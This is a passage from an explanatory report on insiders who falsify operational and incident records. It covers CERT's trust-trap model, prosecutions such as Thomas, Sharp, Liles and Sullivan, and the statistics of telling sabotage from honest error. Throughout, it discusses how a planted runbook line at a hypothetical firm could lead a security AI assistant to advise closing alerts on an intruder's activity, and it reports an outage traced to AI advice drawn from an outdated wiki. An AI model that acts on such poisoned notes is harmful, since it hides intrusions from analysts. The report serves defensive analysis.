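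When a disgruntled employee starts to quarrel, miss work or perform badly, managers who notice may impose a sanction. The sanction curbs the behavior in the balancing loop, B1, but in the reinforcing loop, R2, it deepens the grievance and the behavior gets worse. Moore and colleagues think the outcome depends largely on the individual. Their data support the elements of this model, since 97 percent of the insiders had come to the attention of supervisors or coworkers for worrying conduct, and 97 percent had been through a stressful event, a category that includes sanctions. The data can't show how often sanctions work, because an employee who calmed down after a reprimand would not have become a case.

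Loop R3 turns from the insider's conduct to technical preparations, such as downloading hacking tools or creating a secret account. Some of these steps open access paths, or routes into the system, that management doesn't know about. Such paths make the insider's activity easier to conceal, so the organization discovers less of it. In the modelers' interpretation, a cautious insider may then grow bolder. In 87 percent of the modeled cases the organization failed to detect technical preparations, and in 75 percent the insider created unknown access paths. The modelers' examples of warning signs at this stage include a failure to document systems or software, which is a problem with operational notes, although the insider omits them rather than writing misleading ones.

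### The trust trap

The remaining part of the model is the *trust trap*, CERT's name for a loop in which trust lowers monitoring, so that managers find fewer warning signs and their trust rises. It depends on a distinction between actual risk, which reflects the warning signs that an insider gives, and perceived risk, which reflects only those that the organization discovers. The loop has five steps:

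1. Managers trust an employee, often for good reasons.
2. They skip some checks on the employee, or let the checks lapse under the pressure of other work.
3. Because they check less, they discover fewer warning signs.
4. Because they discover few signs, they judge the risk to be low.
5. The low perceived risk confirms their trust, and they relax the checks further.

The model contains the loop twice, as R4a and R4b, because managers can monitor both how people behave and what they do on computers. The loop is reinforcing because two of its links connect variables that move in opposite directions (more trust means less monitoring, and more perceived risk means less trust). According to Moore and colleagues, monitoring keeps deteriorating until a major compromise is obvious to everyone.

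A small calculation, which is not part of CERT's model, makes the mistake easier to see. Let $P$ be the number of warning signs an employee gives in a year, $m$ the share of them that monitoring picks up, and $D$ the number that managers discover:

$$D = mP$$

Suppose the backup engineer at Tarn gives ten warning signs a year. Managers discover five of them when $m = 0.5$. If they relax and $m$ falls to 0.1, they discover only one, and may conclude that the engineer has settled down even though the engineer's conduct has not changed. Managers can draw conclusions about $P$ from $D$ only if they also know $m$, and in the trust trap $m$ falls without anyone tracking it.

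In the trap's loop, trust changes what the organization can see, and the employee may be entirely honest. The trap doesn't imply that trusted employees are especially dangerous, and Moore and colleagues don't recommend general suspicion. They note that trust helps morale and productivity, and that heavy monitoring makes staff feel watched. They suggest monitoring everybody for a limited set of signs and looking more closely at a person when some appear. A discovery can then reverse the loop by raising the perceived risk, so that managers monitor more and discover more. However, this remedy depends on a first sign, and an employee who signs in normally, uses ordinary commands and shows no grudge may not provide one.

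The trust trap has the least published support of any part of the model. Moore and colleagues give the percentage of cases behind each of seven general observations, but none of the seven concerns trust. They say that they saw the model's key elements in a majority of cases, which is less informative than a count. The third step of the trap needs little evidence, because people who look less find less almost by definition. It is also plausible that managers relax their checks on employees they trust and take an absence of findings as reassurance, but these are claims about behavior, and the case percentages don't show whether they are true.

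Every arrow in the model calls for similar caution, because it means that one thing led to another, while the percentages record only how often something was present. Psychologists and security specialists worked together to draw the arrows from the histories of people who had attacked, with no comparison group of resentful employees who never did. Some of the counts may also depend on who coded the cases. In 2008 the modelers found a "personal predisposition" to malicious behavior, such as a history of breaking rules, in all of their cases. In slides from 2006, Cappelli and colleagues put the figure at 60 percent at most and marked the rest as unknown, though they may have counted a different set of cases.

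Moore and colleagues warn that findings from their comparison of cases can't be generalized with any confidence to a larger population. They also state that their countermeasures rest on expert opinion, because the files rarely contained evidence of what worked. The model is best used as a list of mechanisms to look for, since it doesn't give the probability that any of them is at work in a particular company.

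### Which cases reach the record

Recent criminal cases resemble the sabotage cases of twenty years ago. In the Akhter case, government databases were allegedly deleted. Daniel Rhyne, an infrastructure engineer, locked his company's administrators out of its systems and demanded a ransom. He was sentenced to 32 months in October 2026. Ezekiel Potter, another recently convicted insider, was also openly destructive. None of these acts could have stayed secret for long; a ransom demand, for instance, can't succeed unless the victim knows about the attack.

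This pattern certainly reflects how cases become known, and it may also reflect how insiders behave. An act enters a collection like CERT's only if somebody notices it, recognizes it as deliberate, traces it to a person and makes it public, usually by reporting it to the police. In the IT and telecommunications study, organizations detected 86 percent of the incidents only after a noticeable irregularity or an outage. In the sabotage study, 90 percent of the insiders faced criminal charges. According to Keeney and colleagues, organizations may not report an insider because the damage is too small to justify a prosecution, because there is too little evidence, or because they fear bad publicity. If a false note looks merely outdated, an organization may never consider reporting it, because nobody realizes that it was deliberate.

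Statisticians call this a selection effect. The collection contains only the cases that passed through the filter, and the filter favors one kind of case. If $N$ is the number of quiet falsifications that insiders commit and $s$ is the share of them that become known cases, then

$$\text{quiet cases on record} = N \times s$$

Researchers can count only the cases that become known. Suppose that insiders commit 50 loud acts, of which 80 percent become known, and 50 quiet falsifications, of which 2 percent do. The record will contain 40 loud cases and one quiet one. It would look the same if there were only 5 quiet falsifications and 20 percent of them became known. Researchers could not tell the two situations apart by studying the 41 recorded cases. CERT's files are therefore equally consistent with quiet falsification being rare and with its being common but well hidden.

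Some quiet cases do come to light, often late. The state agency manager's fraud lasted more than two years. Cappelli and colleagues opened their 2006 talk with the case of a financial institution that discovered $691 million in losses, which a trusted employee had covered up for five years. These cases show that insiders can hide their actions for years, but they can't be used to estimate how many other cases are still going on.

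Surveys cover slightly more incidents, since respondents can include those that never reached the police. In a 2006 survey of 434 security and law enforcement executives by the Secret Service, CERT and *CSO Magazine*, respondents attributed 58 percent of incidents to outsiders, 27 percent to insiders and 15 percent to unknown sources. But respondents can report only what they have noticed, so an executive who believes a planted line in a runbook is correct would not report it.

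### What carries over to notes that an assistant reads

The joint study's cases date from 1996 to 2002, long before assistants retrieved runbooks for analysts, so applying them to such assistants always involves some inference. A few lessons require little inference because they hold whether a person or an assistant reads the page. Most saboteurs turned against their employer after some event at work, and many had already held powerful access for some time. An account with years of honest edits can therefore make a dishonest one the week after a demotion.

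System logs helped to identify the insider in 70 percent of the sabotage cases. A wiki's page history could likewise help to identify who planted a note, provided that the author can't alter it and that somebody has a reason to look. The forged entry about the supervisor illustrates the risk of alteration, and the unread change log shows that a record can go unchecked.

CERT's advice on departing employees covers individual accounts, shared passwords and open connections. Moore and colleagues add that a planted logic bomb is also a kind of access path, because it lets the insider act on the network after the company has cut every direct connection. A false note in a search index would work in much the same way. Tarn can close the backup engineer's account, but the engineer's text stays in the index and the assistant will keep retrieving it. No CERT case shows this happening, though it is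 a fairly safe inference from how retrieval works. CERT's advice therefore needs to extend to what departing employees have written, and a company could review a departing administrator's recent edits along with the accounts.

It is harder to say who would notice a misleading note. In the sabotage study, people outside the security staff, including customers who found that something had stopped working, detected 71 percent of the incidents. An instruction for the SOC to ignore certain alerts breaks nothing that a customer would see. If an assistant also recommends closing the ticket before an analyst has formed a view, people may have fewer chances to notice something odd. CERT's data cannot be used to test this, and an assistant might equally help by pointing out that two pages contradict each other.

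Applying the trust trap to an assistant is even more speculative. In CERT's version, managers relax their checks because they trust a person. At Tarn, the note would lead to weaker checks. The assistant would follow the note, analysts would close the alerts, and nobody would investigate the backup account or find anything that contradicted the note. After a year, the page might look reliable because it had never caused a known problem. As in CERT's version, an organization that stops investigating an alert also stops learning whether the alert was harmless. It is unknown whether analysts would review such a page less often.

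The behavioral warning signs carry over least. In the 2005 study, 80 percent of the saboteurs had drawn attention for worrying or inappropriate behavior before the incident. Such signs may help against an angry administrator, but the typical fraud profile includes no public grievance, and watching the owner of a hijacked account reveals nothing about the intruder. If an intruder wrote the Tarn line, managers could watch the backup engineer for months and see only normal work.

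## Cases in which trusted staff altered operational or incident records

CERT's files end in the early 2000s and rarely describe the altered records in detail. Court opinions and prosecutors' statements from later cases give more detail, and in several of those cases the culprit was on the team responding to the incident. Nobody in these cases went to prison for a single false sentence in a runbook, but together the cases include most of what someone who wrote one would do: remove information, falsify it, or influence what investigators look for and conclude.

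### An administrator who deleted wiki pages

Michael Thomas was the IT operations manager of ClickMotive, a software and web hosting company that had given him full access to its network and authority to read any data and change any setting. After the company fired his friend in the IT department, he damaged its systems from Friday evening to Monday morning. Costa (2017) wrote the opinion on his appeal, *United States of America v. Michael Thomas*, for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

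Much of this was destruction, such as deleting 625 files of backup history. Two of his acts are closer to writing misleading notes. He deleted pages from the internal wiki that employees routinely used for troubleshooting, and he entered false contact details for various employees in the system that paged staff about faults, so that they would not receive its automatic alerts.

An employee who finds a page missing knows that something is wrong, and ClickMotive's staff testified that it was strange for the pages to be missing. The false contacts were harder to notice. The paging system used whatever contacts it had on file, and to the people it failed to reach, it would have seemed that nothing had gone wrong. According to Costa, this kept the damage from being detected until the weekend was over. The software acted on a false entry because someone authorized to make entries had made it, much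 as Tarn's assistant would act on the backup line. A false contact is easier to expose than the backup line, however, because anyone can test it by sending a message.

On Sunday evening Thomas entered the office with another employee's credentials and left a resignation letter for the company to find the next day. He also changed a setting so that remote access would fail the next time somebody rebooted the system. Repairs cost more than $130,000. He later told the FBI that he was frustrated and wanted to make his replacement's job harder.

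The prosecution took much longer than the discovery. Thomas fled to Brazil two days before the grand jury met and surrendered nearly three years later. A jury convicted him in June 2016. In a summary published in *Opening Appellate Brief filed in U.S. v. Thomas* (Dissent, 2017), his lawyer said the government had recommended 41 months. The judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in custody, three years of supervised release and $131,391 in restitution.

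### Permission to edit and permission to damage

On appeal Thomas challenged only one element of the offense. The law required that he had caused damage "without authorization", and he argued that his job had authorized it:

1. His duties included deleting data, removing programs and taking systems offline.
2. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law on computer crime, defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. The definition does not mention harm, so his routine work was damage.
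3. ClickMotive had authorized that work.
4. Nothing he damaged while he held the job could therefore be damage without authorization.

The court accepted the first three steps of Thomas's argument for the sake of argument but rejected the fourth. If Thomas were right, the provision would not apply to any employee who deliberately wrecked a system, as long as deleting files was part of the job.

Thomas had taken the fourth step from cases about unauthorized *access*. Those courts read "without authorization" to mean having no right to enter at all, because the statute has a separate phrase for insiders who exceed the access they were given. The damage provision has no such phrase, and its "without authorization" describes the damage, so the court asked whether Thomas had permission for each particular act. It suggested looking at the "expected norms of intended use" when an employee has broad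 powers, and it thought no reasonable employee could believe he was allowed to falsify contacts in an alert system.

The provision also requires intent to cause damage. Two neighboring provisions do not, but they apply only to people who intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. One covers reckless damage, and the other covers damage that results in loss, even if the person was not at fault. If the Tarn line counts as damage, an intruder who planted it through the engineer's account could therefore be liable for recklessness, while the engineer would be liable only if the damage was intentional.

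It is unclear whether the line would count as damage. The definition covers the integrity of information, which could include a sentence on a wiki. But Costa assumed, without deciding, that damage requires no harm, and noted that some courts do require a negative effect on the system. The jury also convicted Thomas on a single count covering the whole weekend, so the court did not have to decide whether deleting the wiki pages alone was a crime.

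ClickMotive also had no specific policy on changes to the wiki. The court inferred that Thomas lacked permission from how much he did in a few days, his use of borrowed credentials, his flight and the timing of his resignation. A couple of weeks after that weekend, before the FBI had contacted him, he also told his friend that he might have broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Prosecutors would have a much weaker case if the only evidence were one edit to a page that the defendant maintained. Thomas also argued that the law was too vague, but the court held that someone whose conduct the law clearly prohibits cannot raise that objection, and it did not decide how the law applies to borderline cases.

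In April 2025, a grand jury in South Carolina indicted William Taylor, a former senior support employee of a company that ran chemical systems for a poultry plant. According to Midpage's *United States v. Taylor* (2025), a summary of the indictment, the company revoked his official credentials when he left in May 2023, but his network and login access to the control systems still worked. Prosecutors allege that he changed the chemical doses, disabled alarms and replaced the email addresses that received notifications. A newspaper report reproduced by Penn State Food Safety (2025) calls him a "disgruntled" former employee. The charges use the recklessness provision for outsiders, which fits someone who had lost the right to access the systems. If the allegations are true, he interfered with the plant's alerts in much the same way as Thomas did with ClickMotive's.

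### A responder who investigated his own theft

Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer at Ubiquiti, a maker of wireless equipment, and an administrator of its Amazon cloud account. In December 2020 he used his access to copy gigabytes of confidential data, and he changed several records to cover it up. One change was to the log retention policies, which determine how long a system keeps its records. According to the indictment, he set certain logs to expire after one day, so the system would delete them automatically.

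Besides removing information with that change, he falsified some by renaming session files so that his activity would appear to belong to coworkers, according to the Justice Department's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*. An investigator who found the renamed files would have suspected the wrong person.

Ubiquiti discovered the theft and told its customers about it on January 11, 2021. The Record reports that the company put Sharp on the response team without knowing he was behind the hack. While on the team, he sent the company an anonymous ransom note demanding 50 bitcoin, then worth about 1.9 million dollars, for returning the files and identifying a supposed back door. The note gave his colleagues an outside attacker and a back door to look for. He would also have been able to watch how they reacted, although the prosecutors' statements do not describe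 what he did or wrote on the team.

Sharp used a virtual private network, which hides a user's internet address, for most of the theft. According to the Justice Department's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*, his real address became visible while he was copying data, after a brief internet outage at his home. FBI agents searched his house on March 24, 2021, about three months after the theft, and arrested him that December.

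Even after the search, he posed as a whistleblower who had worked on the response and told journalists that an unidentified hacker had gained full administrator access to Ubiquiti's cloud accounts. He had in fact worked on the response, which gave readers a reason to believe the rest of his account. The company's shares fell about 20 percent over two days, a loss of more than 4 billion dollars in market value.

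Sharp pleaded guilty to three charges, including intentionally damaging a protected computer. Prosecutors had described his changes to log retention as part of that damage, though his job gave him administrator access. This is consistent with the Thomas ruling, but a guilty plea doesn't settle the legal question. At sentencing in May 2023, he claimed that the theft had begun as an "unsanctioned security drill" that made the network safer. The judge rejected this claim and sentenced him to six years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023). Security staff do run drills, but his ransom demand may have made the claim less believable.

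### An analyst who redirected a ransom demand

Ashley Liles was an IT security analyst at Oxford BioMedica, a British gene therapy company, when an outside attacker broke into its systems on February 27, 2018, and demanded 300,000 pounds in bitcoin. According to Computer Weekly's *Bumbling IT security analyst convicted of blackmail offences*, the company assigned him to the response, alongside colleagues and the police. He used what he learned from that work to try to collect the ransom himself.

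Police gave two slightly different accounts of how Liles tried to redirect the payment to himself. In the version that The Comet published in May 2023, he opened a board member's private emails more than 300 times, altered the original blackmail message and replaced the attacker's payment address with his own. In the July statement, which Dissent (2023) reproduced in *UK*, he changed the attacker's email address to an almost identical one and used it to send another message with his own payment details. Both accounts may be true, but a company trying to protect its incident records would need a different check for each. Comparing the blackmail message with a saved copy of the original would expose an alteration. A new message from a lookalike address leaves the original intact, so somebody has to compare the two addresses closely.

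He needed to fool the executives deciding whether to pay, and he pressed them to pay, but they refused. The company discovered the unauthorized access to the emails, and investigators traced it to his home address. He had wiped his devices a few days before his arrest, but police recovered the data.

Liles first denied involvement, then pleaded guilty in May 2023, more than five years after the attack. Two months later a judge sentenced him to three years and seven months. The Comet reported that the judge cited outside costs of 245,000 pounds. Liles was an authorized responder, but unlike Thomas and Sharp, he had no right to open the mailboxes he used, so he was not an authorized editor. He knew from working on the response what a convincing demand would look like, but his unauthorized access led to his discovery.

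### A breach relabeled as research

Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, had authority over how the company described its incidents. In October 2016 hackers downloaded the names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people from Uber's cloud storage. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was already investigating a similar breach from 2014, and Sullivan had testified to it about Uber's security.

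McKeown (2025), in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*, describes how Sullivan and a group of Uber staff tracked down the hackers and pressed them to sign a nondisclosure agreement. The agreement recast the hack as research under Uber's bug bounty program, which paid outside researchers for reporting weaknesses. Uber paid the hackers 100,000 dollars. Sullivan did not tell Uber's general counsel, although he told other employees that he had. He also approved new statements to the FTC that the stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it was not.

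Of these cases, the Uber agreement most resembles the Tarn line in how it treated the facts. It did not hide that outsiders had reached the data, but it put the event in a category that called for a payment and no further alarm, much as the runbook line reclassifies night-time alerts. The bug bounty label was available because such programs let outsiders probe a company's systems. But researchers in these programs have permission beforehand, and McKeown held that Uber could not authorize the hackers' access after the fact.

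The label lasted for over a year. In the fall of 2017 Sullivan told the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, about the incident but falsely said that the hackers had downloaded no data, and left out the scale of the breach and the size of the payment. Khosrowshahi learned the truth, fired him and disclosed the breach. A jury convicted Sullivan of obstruction and of concealing a felony. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in March 2025 and denied a rehearing that November. The Supreme Court docket for *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026) shows that in March 2026 he asked the justices to hear the case. A second signature from the group of employees who had helped to produce the agreement would not have exposed it.

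### Incident responders convicted of extortion

In 2026 three security professionals went to prison for working with BlackCat, a criminal group that supplied ransomware to partners for a share of the proceeds. Ryan Goldberg worked for the incident response firm Sygnia and Kevin Martin negotiated ransoms for DigitalMint, according to The Record's *Cyber incident responders who carried out ransomware attacks given 4-year sentences*. The third man, Angelo Martino, was also a ransom negotiator. In 2023 the three attacked companies across the United States and extorted about $1.2 million in bitcoin from one. They had agreed to give BlackCat 20 percent of any ransom, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*.

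Martino also sold information about his employer's clients to BlackCat. From April 2023 he negotiated for five ransomware victims and passed on their insurance limits and internal negotiating positions without the clients' or his employer's knowledge, the Justice Department said when he pleaded guilty. An extortionist who knows a victim's insurance limit knows roughly how much to hold out for. Martino was sentenced to 70 months in July 2026, and investigators had by then seized $10 million in assets, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. Goldberg and Martin had each been sentenced to four years in April.

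Prosecutors did not accuse any of the three of altering a record. Martino's clients relied on a negotiator who was working for the other side, but their incident files could still have been entirely accurate. The sentencing announcements don't explain how investigators caught him, but he pleaded guilty three years after the scheme began. A company that trusts a note because a responder wrote it is assuming that the responder wants the response to succeed, and these convictions show that this assumption can be wrong.

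### Which acts are hardest to notice

| Person | Information removed | Information falsified | Response or investigation steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | Wiki pages and backup history | Alert contacts | Kept alerts from staff during the weekend |
| Sharp | Logs, through shorter retention | Session file names | Pointed to coworkers, then to an outside hacker |
| Liles | Data on his own devices | The ransom demand, its sender's address or both | Pressed executives to pay him instead of the attacker |
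| Sullivan | Key facts, from his account to the new chief executive | The description of the hack | Misled the FTC and the new chief executive |
| Martino | None alleged | None alleged | Helped the attackers raise their clients' ransoms |

A false entry, like the forged log entry in CERT's files, is harder to notice than a gap. Martino's kind of steering may leave nothing in the company's records. If somebody planted the Tarn line, it is a false entry like the false contacts and the Uber agreement, and it also steers every later responder who reads it.

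Sharp and Liles were both identified through a home internet address, which neither had managed to falsify. Reading the altered records more carefully would probably not have identified either man. Both crimes also had a victim who was looking for the culprit. A false line in a runbook may have no such victim, at least until somebody misuses the backup account.

### The public record on security copilots

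None of these prosecutions involved an AI assistant that relied on the altered record. Thomas, Sharp, Liles and Sullivan all acted before security copilots were on the market. Their cases show that trusted staff falsify operational records and that colleagues, executives and simple alerting software act on them. They don't show how often a copilot would act on such records, or whether one already has.

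The Meta incident was real, but the bad advice came from an AI agent, and a person followed it. Of the other examples described earlier, the fake sales report comes from a research experiment and the rogue insider's playbook from a Microsoft training scenario. Both are evidence that the mechanism is possible, but neither is an actual incident.

Confirming a real case in which a false note misled an AI assistant would take more evidence than prosecutors needed against Thomas. Investigators would have to recover the note as it read at the time and show that the assistant retrieved it. They would also have to show that the note changed the assistant's recommendation, perhaps by running the same alert again without it. They would then need evidence that the author knew the note was false or that an intruder had used the account. A wiki's page history can supply the old text, but showing that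 the assistant retrieved it requires a log of retrieved passages. Without that log, a company might be able to prove that an employee lied but not that the lie affected the assistant's recommendation.

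## Why a misleading note can pass for a mistake

An employee who plants a false line in a runbook can later call it a mistake, and the excuse is often believable because honest staff make the same mistakes. Michael Thomas had to argue that his job authorized the damage he did, whereas whoever wrote the Tarn line could simply admit it was wrong, apologize and correct it.

*Plausible deniability* is the condition in which an innocent explanation of an act remains credible on the available evidence. Bayes' rule applies here as it did to session signals. With $M$ for a malicious edit, $I$ for an innocent error and $E$ for whatever the investigators have found, it multiplies the initial odds of malice by the likelihood ratio

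$$\frac{P(E\mid M)}{P(E\mid I)}$$

The likelihood ratio measures how much better malice predicts the evidence than error does. A saboteur might well write a line that wrongly calls night-time alerts harmless, but so might a busy engineer. The ratio is then close to 1, so the line alone is almost no evidence of intent. Damage is evidence of malice only to the extent that malicious edits tend to do more damage than honest errors on the same page.

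A *deniable fault* is a false statement or omission in a note that an honest author could easily have made. It can become less deniable if investigators later find a log or an old version of the page that an honest mistake would not explain.

### Five kinds of deniable fault

| Fault | Innocent explanation | What would strain that explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated step | The system changed and nobody updated the page | The step was never correct, or the author added it after the change |
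| Omission | The author forgot something or thought it obvious | An earlier version had the missing material and the author removed it |
| Exception drawn too widely | The author wanted to stop false alarms and did not work out exact limits | The excess part of the exception had never produced a false alarm |
| Wrong cause in a closed ticket | The analyst guessed under time pressure | The ticket records a check that the analyst never ran |
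| Wrong contact | Somebody changed jobs, or the author mistyped an address | The contact never belonged to anyone in that role |

Outdated steps and omissions are the easiest to explain as mistakes because both can arise without anyone doing anything. When a step becomes outdated because nobody updated it, the page history contains no edit to question. Someone has to decide to add an overly broad exception, but there is nearly always a legitimate reason for it.

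A wrong cause in a ticket is easier to challenge because the ticket concerns one event, and the logs of that event may still exist. A wrong contact is the easiest fault to expose, and several wrong contacts at once, as in the Thomas case, would be hard to explain as typing mistakes.

The Tarn line could be an outdated step, or it could be an exception that is too broad if the backups run for an hour and the line covers the whole night.

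### How often honest notes are wrong

Microsoft's engineers maintain more than 50,000 troubleshooting guides, the company's name for runbooks. *AutoTSG* (Shetty, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) sorted 428 pieces of reader feedback left on 394 of these guides over four months. Missing information, a category that includes missing contacts, made up 32 percent of the feedback, incorrect information 11 percent and outdated content nearly 7 percent. These are shares of comments, most of them complaints, so they don't show what proportion of the guides are wrong.

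*StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 92 heavily used Microsoft guides for faults. Two annotators independently checked each guide line by line, and the researchers concluded that most were not ready for automation as written. Database instructions accounted for 27 percent of the problems, most often because a query contained a fixed value, such as a time range, that should change with each incident. An engineer who runs such a query unaltered searches the wrong hours and may find nothing, so at Tarn this oversight could hide an intruder as effectively as a deliberately false instruction.

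Outdated text can also survive for a long time in public. In *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022) searched for documentation that still named a piece of code after developers had deleted it. Among the 1,000 most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, 28.9 percent had at least one such reference at the time of the study, and 82.3 percent had had one at some point. The references typically lasted for years. Documentation goes out of date silently, as Tan and colleagues put it, without the error message that broken software produces. Their method finds only references to deleted code, so it would miss a false statement about what a system normally does.

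The best evidence on wide exceptions comes from detection rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traces nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that many security teams use. When a rule produces too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule raises no alert. They added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7 percent remain in force after three years.

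In one example, antivirus upgrades kept triggering a rule about deleted system tasks. The maintainer made the rule ignore every deletion by a machine account. This stopped the false alarms, but the exception covered much more than upgrades. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran consider each such decision reasonable on its own. Although these maintainers work on a shared collection rather than in a company's SOC, analysts at Tarn would feel the same pressure to silence a noisy alert, and nobody there would be responsible for removing old exceptions either.

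Closed tickets are often wrong too, at least in software development. *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019) checked 11,295 tickets that were labeled "bug" and linked to code changes. In the median project, 42.3 percent had the wrong label, mostly because they were really requests for improvements. Giving a ticket the wrong type is a milder error than recording the wrong cause for a security alert, so this figure can't be applied to a SOC.

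*SIR-Bench* (2026) puts SOC analysts' typical detection rate for real attacks at 85 to 90 percent, citing only unspecified "SOC operational data". If that is roughly right, competent and honest analysts dismiss at least one attack alert in ten. Wrong closures are still a small share of all closures because attacks are rare. Suppose Tarn receives 10,000 alerts, of which ten are attacks, and analysts miss one attack while correctly closing 7,500 harmless alerts. About 99.99 percent of the dismissed alerts are then harmless, a share that *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) uses to measure how reliable closures are. Few teams would recheck closures with that record. If a closure does turn out to have dismissed an attack, it is unremarkable when compared with the one attack in ten that honest analysts miss, which is a more relevant comparison than the error rate across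 all closures.

AI-written runbooks probably won't make errors rare. *FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) generated guides from past incidents under strict rules against inventing content, but only 11 of 26 engineers rated the guides' factual accuracy positively. The survey was small and covered only one system.

None of these studies asked whether any of the errors was deliberate. A few malicious ones could be among those they counted.

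### Two outages with no sign of malice

Staff have good reason to follow written guidance, but this habit makes a bad page dangerous. Shetty and colleagues found that engineers handling Microsoft's two most severe classes of incident needed about 13 hours on average when they had opened a linked guide and 19 when there was none, although incidents with guides may also be easier to fix.

In March 2026 the press reported that AI tools had contributed to a run of outages on Amazon's retail site. Amazon disputes much of that coverage but confirms one case in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company says none of the outages involved AI-written code, and it attributes this one to a user error that its systems allowed to spread too far. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a wider dispute.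 According to the Financial Times, an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting.

The dispute is about how much AI contributed overall, and both accounts include the outdated wiki. Nobody has suggested that anyone planted the page. But a planted page could have reached the engineer through the tool in the same way, and people would probably have assumed at first that it was just out of date.

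An omission contributed to a much worse outage in Australia on September 18, 2025, during a firewall upgrade at the telephone company Optus. The plan for the work did not clearly include rerouting calls before engineers isolated the firewall, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), which lists mistakes found by an independent review. Engineers at Nokia, the contractor, then chose a written procedure that lacked the same step. RNZ (2025) reports that Nokia also approved the procedure and that Optus had given Nokia incorrect instructions. About 75 percent of the more than 600 emergency calls made through the affected part of the network failed, according to Information Age, which also reports a link to multiple deaths. The serious harm does not make sabotage a better explanation than a series of ordinary mistakes.

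### A worked example at Tarn

Nobody has measured how often misleading edits are malicious, but suppose that companies like Tarn see 100 innocent ones for every malicious one. A misleading edit picked at random would then have about a 1 percent chance of being malicious.

Now suppose that an intruder uses Tarn's backup account at night to copy files, and the runbook line leads analysts to close the alerts. The error has covered the intruder's activity. Assume that this happens with 80 percent of malicious edits, because their authors choose them for the purpose, and with 1 percent of innocent ones, by coincidence. The likelihood ratio is 80, and the odds become

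$$\frac{0.80}{0.01}\times\frac{1}{100}=0.8$$

Odds of 0.8 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 44 percent. In a group of 10,100 misleading edits, 100 would be malicious and 10,000 innocent. Of these, 80 malicious edits and 100 innocent ones would cover an intrusion. The match raises the probability of malice from about 1 percent to about 44 percent, but an honest mistake is still slightly more likely.

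Investigators may find a second misleading edit from the same account, such as a wrong contact for the storage team, that covers another part of the intrusion. If the two matches are independent, investigators can multiply the odds by 80 again, which brings them to 64 to 1, or about 98 percent. An author can explain each edit separately as an ordinary mistake, but it is much harder to explain why both helped the same intruder.

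### How the calculation can mislead

The 98 percent depends on every assumption, and modest changes to some of them bring it down a long way.

| Assumption changed | Probability of malice after one match | After two matches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 98% |
| 1,000 innocent edits per malicious one, instead of 100 | 7% | 86% |
| 10 percent of innocent errors cover an intrusion, instead of 1 percent | 7% | 39% |
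| After one innocent match, a second is 50 percent likely | 44% | 56% |

The 1 percent rate of innocent matches may be much too low. Of the SigmaHQ exclusions that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran classified by file path, 64.1 percent could be matched by a program without special privileges just by using a suitable file name. People wrote these exclusions to reduce noise. An intruder can also read the runbook and then work in whatever gap it leaves. An honest error then covers the intrusion because the intruder adapted to it, so the match is no evidence about the person who wrote the line.

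Two edits may not be independent if the same person wrote both. Suppose the backup engineer sincerely believed that the backups ran all night and wrote that on two pages. If one page happens to cover the intrusion, the other probably does too. The last row of the table allows for this, and there the second match adds only 12 percentage points.

Investigators can also fool themselves by looking for matches after the event. They might compare the note with the intrusion on 20 features, such as the hour, the server and the type of file. If each feature has a 1 percent chance of matching by accident, the chance of at least one accidental match is

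$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 0.18$$

Even if a malicious note always produced at least one match, the likelihood ratio would be only about 5.5, and the probability of malice would rise from 1 percent to about 5 percent. An investigator who reported the single match and left out the 19 failed comparisons would make the ratio look as if it were up to 100. Deciding which features count before comparing them, or reporting all 20 results, would avoid this.

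In hospitals, suspicion often begins with an unusual number of deaths among one professional's patients, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS publishes report on dealing with uncertainty in medical “murder” cases*. In Leiden University's *In a normal murder case, you actually have a body* (2023), the statistician Richard Gill warns that investigators who see such a cluster may assume there is a murderer and concentrate on evidence that fits. Tarn's investigators could make the same mistake about an engineer whose faulty edits cluster by chance.

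### The cost of accusing honest staff

If Tarn treated all 10,100 misleading edits as sabotage, it would accuse 10,000 honest people to catch 100 saboteurs. If it accused only the people whose edits had covered an intrusion, it would still accuse 100 honest people along with 80 saboteurs. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) makes the same point about intrusion alarms, where even a low false alarm rate produces a huge number of false alarms because almost all the activity is harmless.

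Such reasoning contributed to the wrongful conviction of the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk. Police arrested her on suspicion of murder in 2001, and she received a life sentence. A court declared her innocent in 2010 (Gill, Fenton and colleagues, 2021, *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases*). An accusation over a runbook would rarely have such severe consequences, but it could easily end a career in security.

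Organizations sometimes punish staff for serious errors without alleging malice. After the Optus review, the company's chairman promised financial penalties and "termination in appropriate cases" for staff held accountable, according to Information Age. Surfing Complexity contrasts the review with the blameless incident reviews that technology companies at least claim to support. Those reviews aim to find out how a failure happened without punishing whoever made the mistake.

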